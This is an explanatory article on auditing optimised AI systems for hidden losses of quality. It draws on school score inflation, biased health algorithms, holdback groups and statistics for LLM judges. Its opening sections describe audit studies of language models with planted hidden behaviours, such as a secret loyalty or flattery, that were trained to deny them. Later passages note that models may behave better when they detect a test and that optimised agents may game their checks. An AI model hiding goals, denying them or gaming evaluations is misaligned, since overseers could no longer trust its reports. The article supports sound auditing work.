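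Human teams are hard to recruit and can't play again once they know the answer, so researchers have started to use AI agents instead. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel found seven of ten planted behaviours. It also found behaviour in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, including what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state.

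AuditBench is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, from flattery to a secret loyalty to Russia, in copies of Llama 3.3, making four models for each behaviour and 56 in total. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The investigating agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each tool. It made ten guesses per attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

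| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Petri's summaries and transcripts | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Writing the opening words of the model's replies, in many variations | 51.6% |
| Having the model write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |

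The last two techniques also appeared in Marks and colleagues' study. The three most successful tools all had a second language model generate a varied set of prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, its success rate stayed at about 35%. In two-thirds of the attempts where plain-text continuation was available, the agent never tried it.

The effect of using Petri varied widely between behaviours, which its low figure doesn't show. The agent recognised models that agreed with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 attempts with Petri's transcripts and 17 without them. But it recognised models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 attempts with the transcripts and 60 without. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those that didn't, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation.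 A human auditor given a list of suspected faults could make the same mistake, so it may be worth having one person explore the system before reading anyone else's findings.

These success rates don't account for false alarms, because the agent succeeds if any one of its ten guesses is right. Someone who had the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and succeed 71% of the time, which is better than any of the tools. Every wrong guess takes time to investigate, so a developer would also want to know how many faults the agent reports in a model that has none of them.

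### Do planted behaviours resemble real losses?

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise naturally, citing evidence that such narrow training changes a small part of a model in ways that researchers can read. In their tests, plain-text continuation succeeded in 86.6% of attempts on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, probably because such a model can reproduce parts of those documents. A coding agent that learns to leave security holes would not have been trained on 40,000 documents about them, so this tool would probably be less useful against neglect. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

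The planted behaviours are harder to find in another respect, because the models have learned to deny them. A coding agent that neglects security has not learned to hide the flaw, so a security engineer who opens the right file can see the vulnerability. But the engineer has to know which quality to check, whereas players in an auditing game at least know that there is something to find.

The side effects in the edited models and the changes in Gemini are better evidence that auditors can find unplanned losses. But nobody knows how many other losses the same methods missed. Kempf and colleagues note that they can evaluate only the differences a method finds. Researchers can calculate a miss rate using planted behaviours, but it applies only to faults like the planted ones.

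An auditor could run a more realistic trial by producing the loss through optimisation. The auditor would train one copy of the coding agent on tests alone and another on tests plus a security review. Colleagues who didn't know about the difference would then try to find it. If they failed, the auditor would have reason to doubt a clean report on the real agent. Even if they succeeded, a clean report would be limited evidence, because models may behave better when they detect a test than in ordinary use.

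## Which comparisons reveal a hidden loss of quality?

An auditor who suspects a loss of quality needs a comparison that can confirm and measure it. If a reviewer finds security holes in 24% of a coding agent's programs, the auditor can't tell from that figure alone whether training on tests made the agent worse. The auditor could compare it with results on a different test, an earlier model's work, the outcome people want, or the experience of users who never received the new version. Each comparison detects only some losses.

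### A second test that nobody trained for

Pupils who have learned more mathematics should do better on any reasonable mathematics test, whereas those who have only learned how the official test works will improve on that test and hardly at all on others. Education researchers therefore compare gains on the official test with gains on an *audit test*, which covers the same subject but carries no rewards or penalties. They call a rise in scores that exceeds the rise in learning *score inflation*. *Adapting to accountability* credits a 1991 study by Daniel Koretz and three colleagues with first identifying it, and notes that it can occur wherever teachers feel strong pressure to raise scores, even without formal rewards.

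Researchers usually express gains in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary, so that they can compare tests with different scales. Suppose a district's average rises by 0.5 SD on the official test but only 0.1 SD on the audit test, so that 0.4 SD of the gain did not carry over to the audit test. A gain of 0.5 SD would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 69th, and a gain of 0.1 SD only to the 54th.

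Differences in content between the tests may explain some of the missing 0.4. If only 60% of the audit test covers topics in the official test, a genuine gain of 0.5 on those topics would raise the audit score by roughly 0.3, which leaves 0.2 unexplained. The auditor should compare the contents of the tests before calling the whole difference inflation. They should also check the national trend. If audit scores rose by 0.1 across the country, the district's own efforts may have added nothing.

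*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) made this comparison for the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). Pupils had to pass the TAAS to graduate from high school, and the results affected teachers' and head teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. The audit test was the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of pupils across the United States and has no consequences for them or their schools.

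Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the TAAS rose by between 0.31 SD for white pupils and 0.49 SD for the racial or ethnic group that improved most. On NAEP, white pupils gained 0.13 SD and pupils of colour gained 0.15 SD. The TAAS gain therefore exceeded the NAEP gain by 0.18 SD for white pupils and by about 0.34 SD for the group that improved most on the TAAS. The NAEP gains were themselves mostly a national trend. White pupils in Texas gained 0.08 SD more than white pupils nationally, and pupils of colour gained no more than their counterparts elsewhere.

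In fourth-grade mathematics, by contrast, NAEP scores in Texas rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, well above the national increase, although the TAAS gains were larger. An audit test can therefore confirm that part of an improvement is real. It can also change the conclusion about who benefited. In 1998, the gap between white and black fourth-graders in reading was a full standard deviation on NAEP and had grown slightly since 1994, whereas on the TAAS it was about half as large and shrinking.

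Pupils may not try as hard on a test that doesn't matter, which would lower their NAEP scores. Klein and colleagues point out that this shouldn't affect the gains if effort is equally low every year. A change in who takes the test is a more serious problem. Klein and colleagues cite evidence that Texas was excluding more pupils with disabilities from NAEP and that more pupils were dropping out or repeating a year, all of which could have inflated even the modest NAEP gains. In another Texas study, the schools themselves chose which classes would sit the comparison test. An auditor who lets the developer choose the tasks has the same problem.

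The researchers also gave three other tests to about 2,000 pupils in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the TAAS. Pupils who did well on the TAAS mathematics test also tended to do well on a mathematics test with written answers (a correlation of 0.46). But when the researchers compared schools' average scores, the correlation was only 0.02. The three other tests had correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 with one another at school level. With so few schools, the true school-level correlation for the TAAS could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.4 and +0.5, but even the top of that range is below 0.71. A score can be a fair guide to which pupil knows more even when it is useless for judging which school teaches better. Similarly, test results might help a user choose between two programs from one coding agent but not between two agents.

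The 20 schools came from one part of Texas, and Klein and colleagues are reluctant to generalise from them. They didn't investigate what caused the gap between the TAAS and NAEP results. They think narrow test preparation is a plausible explanation, because the state published its questions after each test and the next year's questions looked very similar.

When asked, Kentucky teachers gave test preparation and familiarity with the test much more credit for their schools' early gains than they gave to improved knowledge or skills, according to *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996). A report from the Hoover Institution says that Kentucky's average score on the ACT, a university admissions test, stayed flat through the 1990s while the national average rose slightly. The ACT is a weaker comparison than NAEP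 because it doesn't test a representative sample of pupils.

Critics accept less of this than Koretz does. *Source of Lake Wobegon* argues that there is little evidence that high stakes cause score inflation, and objects that the 1991 study withheld the names of the district and the tests. The Texas results also divided researchers at RAND, the research institute that published them. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* reports that another RAND team had celebrated the state's NAEP gains shortly before. Klein and colleagues explain that the other team asked a different question, comparing states after adjusting for their pupils' backgrounds. An auditor can avoid part of the dispute, because a gap between two tests shows that a gain didn't carry over, even if nobody knows why.

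Researchers still compare trends on state tests with trends on NAEP. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) do this and describe an indirect sign that the trends differ. Analysts can work out which NAEP score corresponds to a state's pass mark. If the state keeps the same test and pass mark but the corresponding NAEP score falls year after year, scores on the state test must be rising faster than scores on NAEP.

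For a coding agent, the audit test could be a new set of unit tests written by programmers who haven't seen the ones used in training. If the pass rate rises from 60% to 80% on the training tests but only from 60% to 64% on the new ones, 16 of the 20 percentage points gained did not carry over to the new tests. The new tests should include different kinds of input, such as a customer name with an apostrophe (O'Brien), because the same tricks could pass tests that resemble the old ones. The new tests still can't detect a loss of readability if they don't measure it.

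### A blind comparison with the reference model

An auditor can look for a hidden loss of quality by giving the optimised model and its reference model the same tasks and having people score the results. If the tasks differed, a difference in difficulty could look like a difference in quality. The scorers shouldn't know which model produced each output, since someone who expects the new model to be careless may look harder for its mistakes. They should also see the outputs in random order, so that neither model benefits if the scorers tire or become stricter.

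Reviewers should score each aspect of quality separately. If the auditor asks only which program is better, a reviewer may prefer the new model's faster program and never mention that it is less secure. Separate scores show the loss of security even if most people would accept it in exchange for speed.

Suppose both models attempt the same 100 database tasks, and a security engineer judges each program:

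| Result for the task | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Both programs are secure | 70 |
| Only the reference model's program is secure | 18 |
| Only the optimised model's program is secure | 6 |
| Neither program is secure | 6 |

The share of secure programs has fallen from 88% to 76%. The 24 tasks on which the models differ are evidence that the drop is real. Programs went from secure to insecure on 18 of them and from insecure to secure on the other 6. If training had no effect on security, those tasks should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. The auditor can then read the 18 newly insecure programs to find out what changed.

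To find out whether one reward caused a loss of quality, an auditor should ask for a model trained the same way but without that reward, like the models that Lamparth and colleagues trained without a length penalty. A comparison with last year's version can't separate the reward's effect from those of other changes if the developer has also added new data and made the model larger.

Blinding scorers takes more than removing the model's name. A scorer could soon learn to recognise the Gemini preview that Kempf and colleagues tested, because it used far more tables than the stable version. After scorers have marked each answer, the auditor can ask them to guess which model wrote it. If they are right about half the time, the blinding has probably worked. If they are right 90% of the time, the auditor could put the answers into a common format, but then the scores would no longer reflect layout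 differences that users might care about.

Conversations pose another problem, because only the first message can be the same for both models. If one assistant asks for an order number and the other promises a refund at once, the customer will reply differently. The auditor can replay a fixed conversation up to a chosen point and compare the next replies, or let each conversation run and compare the final results. Replaying keeps the comparison fair but misses damage that builds up over several turns.

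The comparison also misses faults that are equally common in the reference model and the optimised one. If both write insecure programs 40% of the time, the difference is zero even though the code is bad. An earlier round of training may already have damaged the reference model. The auditor can add work from skilled people as a second point of comparison, as METR did with its maintainers, but the comparison can still miss rare faults and those the scorers don't recognise.

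### Measuring what people actually want

Sometimes an auditor can compare the score with records of the target itself. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, did this for software that American health systems use to choose patients for special care programmes. These programmes offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex health needs. Places are expensive, so the software gives each patient a risk score, and those with the highest scores get priority. According to industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year.

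The developers trained the software to predict a patient's future healthcare costs. Sicker people generally have higher costs, but the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients because they have less access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues used records from 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The Black patients averaged 1.90 active chronic illnesses and $8,442 in annual costs, compared with 1.20 illnesses and $7,540 for white patients. That is about $4,400 per illness for Black patients and $6,300 for white patients, although this division ignores differences in age and severity.

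The researchers then compared patients with the same risk score. The score is fair in the sense they chose if

E[Y | R, white] = E[Y | R, Black]

where Y is the patient's actual health, R is the risk score and E is the average. In words, two groups with the same score should be equally ill. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%.

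They also simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An audit that checked only how well the software predicted its own target would have found much less wrong. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the software predicted costs equally well for both groups. The fault was in the choice of what to predict, so the auditor had to compare the scores with health records. That later study tests whether an auditor could find such a fault without years of records from a whole hospital. Using 1,024 patients, about 3% of its available data, it compared three possible targets: total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic illnesses. It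 reports that its method could identify the least biased target from this sample.

Even a direct measure of health is incomplete. Doctors can't record an illness they haven't diagnosed, and people with less access to care are more likely to have undiagnosed illnesses, so the true gap may be larger than 26.3%. Obermeyer and colleagues also used laboratory results and vital signs, which depend less on a doctor's diagnosis but exist only for people who have been tested. The hospital ultimately wanted to find patients who would benefit from the programme. The sickest may not always benefit most, so illness is also a proxy for benefit, though a better one than cost.

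The study shows how much better patient selection could have been with a different target. It has no reference model, so it doesn't show that optimisation made selection worse, but the comparison between targets may be more useful to a hospital that has to choose one.

Comparing predictions with outcomes can also expose a system that is simply inaccurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. An outside check of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that 88% of its alerts were false alarms. In every 1,000 stays, that works out to about 66 patients with sepsis, of whom the system flagged 22, and roughly 159 false alarms. A doctor who sees alerts one at a time can't easily notice this pattern, and may never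 learn about the cases the system missed.

For a social-media feed, the target may be what users would choose on reflection. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared this with what Twitter's algorithm selected. The algorithm predicted which posts a user would respond to, for example by replying or lingering for two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users and collected, for each user, the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed.

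Each user then answered questions about all the posts from both sets, mixed together in random order. The study combined a measurement of the target with the side-by-side scoring that works for language models. Users rated each post on separate dimensions, including the author's anger, the user's own feelings and hostility towards political opponents, and said whether they wanted to see more posts like it. The researchers had registered all 26 outcomes in advance, so they couldn't pick out only the striking ones afterwards.

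| Outcome | Algorithm's posts compared with the most recent posts |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed in political posts | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 SD |

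Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. If the researchers had asked only about overall satisfaction, they would also have found a small improvement. The loss appears only in the answers about political posts.

GPT-4 also judged features of the posts themselves, such as the author's emotions, and its results broadly agreed with the readers'. People may misjudge an author whose politics they dislike, while a language model can't see images or linked pages and also has biases. Because their weaknesses differ, their agreement is more reassuring than agreement between two similar judges would be.

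Milli and colleagues then ranked the roughly twenty posts by what each user said they wanted to see. The new selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but the fall in hostility came almost entirely from removing posts that attacked the user's own side, and users saw fewer posts from their opponents. Users' stated wishes would therefore also be an incomplete target for optimisation. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, they greatly reduced hostility without showing users more posts from their own side.

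The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users generally, and each answered questions at only one point in time. The most recent posts are also an imperfect baseline, because people follow accounts that the algorithm has previously shown them. The algorithm may therefore add angry posts to the baseline too, which would make its measured effect too small.

### Keeping some users on the old system

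A *holdback* group can show whether a feed changes people over several months, which one set of survey answers can't. Spotify, for example, often leaves 10% of users on the old version after an experiment. If the company picks these users at random, they should resemble everyone else. Both groups also live through the same holidays, news and price changes, so a lasting difference between them probably comes from the new version.

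Suppose a shop gives a new assistant to 90% of its customers and keeps 10% on the old one. The new assistant settles tickets faster but makes more promises that the shop can't keep:

| Time since launch | Still customers, new assistant | Still customers, old assistant |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 99% | 99% |
| Six weeks | 93% | 92% |
| Six months | 78% | 82% |

A six-week test would favour the new assistant, because many customers wouldn't yet have realised that their refund isn't coming. The holdback group lets the shop see this result reverse later and estimate that it loses four more customers in every hundred with the new assistant.

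The shop has to count every customer it originally assigned to each group. If it surveys only those who remain after six months, the new assistant may appear to have more satisfied users because the angriest customers have already left.

Schultzberg describes a tempting shortcut, in which a company predicts each user's *lifetime value* from early behaviour. If the formula heavily weights liked songs, a team can raise likes by 15% and increase the predicted value without making users any more likely to stay. The prediction can't serve as an independent check because it is built from the same short-term signals the team has been trying to raise. Schultzberg adds that companies often judge teams every quarter, and that the team may be working on something else by the time the long-term results arrive. Someone therefore needs to be responsible for reading the holdback results months after the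 launch.

A comparison between users with and without a new version of a system fails if the new version also affects those without it. Milli and colleagues discuss experiments on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and others, which changed users' feeds for two weeks to three months and found no significant effect on political polarisation. But if an algorithm rewards angry posts, people may write more of them, and users on the old feed will see those posts too. Both groups could become more polarised without any difference appearing between them.

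Coding agents could cause the same problem inside a company. If half the engineers on a project use the old agent and half use the new one, the old agent will have to modify code that the new agent wrote. A fall in maintainability would then slow down both groups. The auditor could assign whole projects to one agent or the other, which would reduce the mixing but leave fewer independent units to compare.

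Keeping some users on the old version also has drawbacks. The company has to maintain two systems, and one group gets the worse version for as long as the test lasts. If the old version has a known security hole, leaving customers exposed to it for six months would be hard to defend. Developers can fix the hole and keep the old model, as long as they make the same repair for both groups.

### Should the auditor announce what the audit will check?

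A developer who knows exactly what an audit contains can prepare for it and neglect everything else. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) uses a comparison with speeding drivers to show that whether to keep the contents secret depends on how burdensome good behaviour is.

Suppose the police can watch only 10 miles of a 100-mile road. If they announce which 10, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If they keep the location secret, a driver who speeds has a 10% chance of a fine on any mile. This may be enough to keep cautious drivers under the limit on the whole road. But if drivers gain so much from speeding that a 10% chance of a fine doesn't deter them, they will speed on all 100 miles, and the police would do better to announce the 10.

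The same arithmetic applies to audits. Let s be the share of qualities that the auditor checks, F the penalty for each failure and c the cost of putting one quality right. A developer who cares only about money will put everything right under a secret audit if c is less than sF. Under an announced audit, they will put right only the qualities on the list, but they will do so as long as c is less than F. Suppose there are 100 qualities, the auditor can check 10, and each failure costs the developer £100,000:

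| Cost of putting one quality right | Put right if the list is secret | Put right if the list is public |
|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | 100 | 10 |
| £30,000 | 0 | 10 |
| £150,000 | 0 | 0 |

Lazear concludes that incentives should be concentrated where action is difficult, so pupils who find learning hard should be told exactly what a test will require. An auditor who knows which qualities are expensive to fix can combine announced and secret checks. If 95 of the qualities cost £5,000 each to fix and five cost £30,000 each, the auditor can announce checks on the expensive five and secretly choose five more from the remaining 95. The expected penalty for neglecting one of the 95 is then about £5,300, so the developer fixes all 100. With an entirely secret audit, the developer would fix only 95, and with an entirely public one, only 10.

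The developer must also be unable to guess the list. *“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era* (2014) found that pupils did better on questions about topics that had made up a larger part of their state's earlier tests. The researchers infer that teachers concentrated on the topics they expected to be tested. If an auditor asks about the same few topics every year, the developer can therefore guess most of the list, even when the questions are new.

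Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study a different kind of secrecy. In their model, an employee divides effort between two tasks, and the employer wants a reasonable balance between them. Some employees find the first task easier and others the second. Employees know which kind they are, but the employer doesn't. With a fixed, published rate of pay for each task, the employer can't get both kinds to work on both tasks, even by offering a choice of contracts. The employer can instead announce two pay schemes, one favouring each task, and toss a coin after the work is done to decide which applies.

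Suppose an employee has ten hours and produces 1.1 units an hour on the first task and 1 unit an hour on the second. If each unit pays £2, ten hours on the first task earn £22 and an equal split earns £21, so the employee ignores the second task. Now suppose the coin toss decides which task pays £3 a unit and which pays £1:

| How the employee spends ten hours | If the first task pays more | If the second task pays more | Average |
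|---|---|---|---|
| All on the first task | £33 | £11 | £22 |
| Five on each | £21.50 | £20.50 | £21 |

The average pay for each choice is the same as before, but specialising has become a gamble. An employee who strongly dislikes risk will give up £1 on average for a nearly certain income. More unequal rates would make specialising riskier and push the employee further towards an equal split.

The drawback is that employees want higher pay for taking on risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that an open scheme is always better in three cases: when the employee has no private knowledge about which task is easier, when the employee doesn't dislike risk enough to work on both tasks, or when the employer doesn't value balance enough. They also identify three settings in which the coin toss is better. In the first, the employee only slightly prefers one task to the other. In the second, the employee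 strongly dislikes risk and the employer can measure performance accurately. In the third, spreading effort does little to protect the employee from measurement errors, because the errors are small or tend to affect both tasks together.

These results apply more naturally to the company that builds a model than to the model itself. A company that could lose a large contract after a bad audit may well dislike risk, but reinforcement learning usually raises a model's average reward without accounting for how much the reward varies. If a developer alternates between giving tests a weight of 3 and security a weight of 1, and the reverse, the model gets roughly the same incentive as if both weights were always 2. Changing the weights can still help if security previously had no weight, but the benefit comes from including security, not from the uncertainty.

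Both papers are theoretical, and neither tests an audit of an AI system. They support announcing requirements that take substantial resources to meet, such as a full review of how an agent handles customers' data, while keeping the specific test cases secret. A developer can then prepare by improving data handling in general, but not by storing the answers.

### Keeping the audit measure out of training

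After an audit finds a loss of quality, the developer will naturally want to train the model on the measure that revealed it. For example, if a review shows that an agent writes insecure code, adding a security score to the reward could make its programs safer. But a later rise in that score would no longer be good evidence of better security, because the model might have learned to raise the score without writing safer code.

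In the school example, the official score rose by 0.5 SD and the audit score by 0.1 SD. Suppose the district now rewards schools for the audit score as well, and that score rises by another 0.4 SD. The district would need a third test to tell whether pupils have learned the missing material or their teachers have learned how to prepare them for the audit test.

*The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* (Neal, 2013) explains why a single test does badly at both measuring achievement and rewarding teachers. Test designers make each year's test closely comparable with the last so that it measures pupils reliably, but that consistency also lets teachers work out what to coach. The handbook chapter *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026) adds that evidence collected when little depends on a test isn't enough to justify using the test to hold schools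 accountable.

Choosing between models by their audit scores can inflate the winner's score, even without any training. Suppose ten versions of an agent are equally good, and random error in the audit has a standard deviation of 2 points. The version with the best result will score about 3 points above its true quality on average. A developer who releases that version and reports the same score will exaggerate its quality. Auditing the chosen version again on new tasks removes this overestimate, but not a bias in the scoring method, such as a preference for long comments.

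Several features protect NAEP from this. Each pupil answers only a sample of the questions, so the full test can cover far more material than any one pupil could complete. People other than the class teacher run the sessions. Schools and pupils don't receive their own results, so they have no scores to try to raise. For state testing, Klein and colleagues recommend using one set of measures for decisions about individual pupils and another, based on samples and run by outsiders, for decisions about teachers and schools.

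An AI auditor could draw new tasks from a large private collection and tell the developer how often the agent wrote insecure code, without releasing every task and score. The developer would know what to work on but couldn't train directly on the audit. Withholding tasks makes repairs harder, since engineers usually want to see the program that failed. The auditor can give them some examples and then retire those tasks from the collection.

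Each comparison needs this protection, but they differ in what they can find:

| Design | What it detects | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second test | Gains that depend on the official test's questions or format | Qualities that neither test measures | Writing new tests and keeping them private |
| Blind comparison with the reference model | Changes in each quality that the scorers mark | Losses the reference model already had; faults the scorers can't recognise; rare faults | Expert time to score two sets of outputs |
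| Measuring the target | A score that diverges from what people want, including for particular groups | Outcomes that nobody records; errors in the measure of the target | Access to outcome records, or surveys of users |
| Holdback group | Delayed effects on users or projects | Effects that spread to both groups; harm outside the outcomes tracked | Months of waiting, two systems to maintain and a worse version for some users |

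## How many outputs must be checked, and which ones?

How many outputs an auditor must check depends on the purpose of the audit. Suppose 5% of a coding agent's programs contain a security hole. An auditor needs 59 random programs to be 95% sure of seeing at least one hole, about 310 to estimate the rate with reasonable precision, and about 1,060 from each of two models to detect a rise to 8%. These sample sizes are sufficient only if the reviewer makes no mistakes.

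### Finding a rare fault

If 1% of outputs have a defect, each random output has a 99% chance of being sound, and n outputs have a 0.99ⁿ chance of all being sound. To bring that chance down to 5%, the auditor needs

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − rate) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

or 299 outputs after rounding up. A defect in one output per thousand would take 2,995. Medical researchers plan safety trials in the same way. *A pilot study of safety of sulfamethoxazole, trimethoprim and guaifenesin* assumed that 6% of patients would have an adverse reaction, for which the formula gives 48.4 patients.

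If the auditor finds no defects in n outputs, they can be 95% confident that the true defect rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n), as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives. For 299 outputs, this limit is 1%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the limit at 3/n and also works for subgroups. If only 30 of the 299 programs use a database, the auditor can rule out only defect rates above about 10% for database programs.

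*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm when they report finding none. If a security hole affects 1% of programs, a reviewer who spots every hole must check 299 programs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. A reviewer who spots only 70% of holes must check 427, because the hole would show up in only 0.7% of the reviews.

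### Measuring a rate and detecting a change

*How many to sample?* (Hampton, MacKenzie and Forsyth, 2019) studies the same problem in animal welfare, where inspectors count injuries and deaths. In the paper's example, good outcomes for 27 of 28 animals (96%) would not show that a programme meets a 95% standard, because a programme in which exactly 5% of animals suffer would do at least that well 59% of the time.

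One of their suggested targets is an upper limit no more than 1.5 times the rate. Their formula then requires about 310 cases for a rate of 5% and about 1,630 for a rate of 1%. The inspector would expect about 16 bad outcomes in each sample, so the precision depends mostly on the number of bad outcomes found.

Comparing two models takes more work because both rates are uncertain. The usual formula for the number of outputs from each model is

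n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two defect rates. The value z₁ = 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the models are equally good. The value z₂ = 0.84 gives the audit 80% *power*, so it detects a real change from p₁ to p₂ four times out of five. For a rise from 5% to 8%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1211 / 0.0009, or about 1,060 outputs per model. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 430 outputs per model, while detecting a rise to 6% takes more than 8,000.

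Giving both models the same tasks can reduce the number of outputs that must be checked. Suppose that on 4% of tasks only the new model's program is insecure, and on 1% only the reference model's is. The rise is still three percentage points, but about 430 shared tasks are enough to detect it, because on the other 95% both programs are secure or both are insecure, so those tasks add no noise.

Hampton and colleagues presume that an operator's failure rate is too high until the operator shows otherwise with data, so that a small sample cannot pass as a clean result. If a customer sets a limit of 8%, a developer whose true failure rate is 5% would need to check roughly 440 programs for an 80% chance of proving that it meets the limit.

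### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Few auditors can afford a thousand expert reviews per model, so many use a language model as the judge. Suppose the judge catches 70% of defective outputs and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If it flags 10% of all outputs, the true defect rate is about 7.7%:

| Outputs | Number | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Defective | 77 | 54 |
| Sound | 923 | 46 |
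| All | 1,000 | 100 |

The general correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, is

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

which here is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.077. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges and show that the raw rate can err in either direction. With this judge, the raw rate is too high if fewer than about 14% of outputs are defective and too low if more are.

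The judge's mistakes also make changes harder to detect. A true rise from 5% to 8% appears as a rise from 8.3% to 10.2%, and detecting it takes about 3,450 outputs per model instead of 1,060. That may not matter if the judge is cheap to run, but people still have to measure how often it is wrong. Lee and colleagues include the uncertainty of that measurement in their margin of error, which therefore never falls to zero, however many outputs the judge checks.

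Suppose an auditor can pay for 200 human verdicts and has unlimited verdicts from the judge. The formulas give these approximate 95% margins around the 7.7%:

| Use of the 200 human verdicts | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Measure the judge's errors on 100 defective and 100 sound outputs | ±6.2 points |
| Measure the judge's errors on 30 defective and 170 sound outputs | ±5.0 points |
| Check 200 random outputs and ignore the judge | ±3.7 points |
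| Check 200 random outputs and use the judge to adjust the result | ±3.0 points |

The second row is better than the first because most outputs are sound, so uncertainty about false alarms matters most. The auditor would do even better using human review alone. Lee and colleagues work out when their correction beats human review alone, and this judge is too inaccurate to meet that condition for such an uncommon defect. The last row uses a method called PPI++, which starts from the human verdicts and gives the judge's verdicts only as much weight as their accuracy justifies.

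The advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that an auditor can measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for other models. The models can have different defect rates, provided that the judge's error rates are the same on all of them. Optimisation can change these error rates. Suppose the true share of insecure programs rises from 8% to 10%, but the flaws become subtler and the judge catches only 50% of the insecure programs instead of 70%. An auditor who reuses the old error rates would report a fall from 8% to 6.9%.

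Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. On biology questions, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Estimates corrected with error figures shared across both models put Gemma 33.0 points behind with one judge and 21.8 with another, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. PPI++ with separate human verdicts for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 and 13.7 points, far more than the actual 4.8.

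Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's quality separately for each model, as the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. A clear difference in quality is a reason not to share the figures between models, but sharing can mislead even without one. In mathematics, the judges' quality did not differ significantly between the two models, yet shared figures gave Qwen false leads of 5.7 and 8.9 points when the models were almost equal.

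The correction also stops working for very rare defects. If the judge with a 5% false-alarm rate flags only 3% of outputs, the formula gives a defect rate of −3%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. Its classifier had a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, measured on only 94 cases, so the flag rate below which the estimate becomes negative was uncertain.

### Testing many qualities at once

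An auditor who tests one quality at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. With twenty independent qualities, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the qualities overlap, as readability and ease of maintenance do, the chance is usually lower.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which is twenty here, and require each result to be significant at the 0.25% level. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, but detecting a rise from 5% to 8% then takes about 2,010 outputs per model. The auditor can instead test every quality at the 5% level and repeat the significant tests on new outputs. A false alarm would then have to occur twice for the same quality, and the chance of this happening for at least one of the twenty is about 5%. This saves work if few qualities look worse the first time. But a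 real loss also has to be detected twice, and two tests with 80% power would both detect it only 64% of the time.

### When stratified sampling helps

In *stratified* sampling, the auditor divides outputs into groups and chooses how many to check from each. It helps most when the auditor can tell in advance where defects are likely. If a defect affects 1% of all programs but occurs only in the tenth that use a database, 10% of those programs have it. The auditor must check 29 database programs to be 95% sure of finding the defect, compared with 299 if they sample from all programs.

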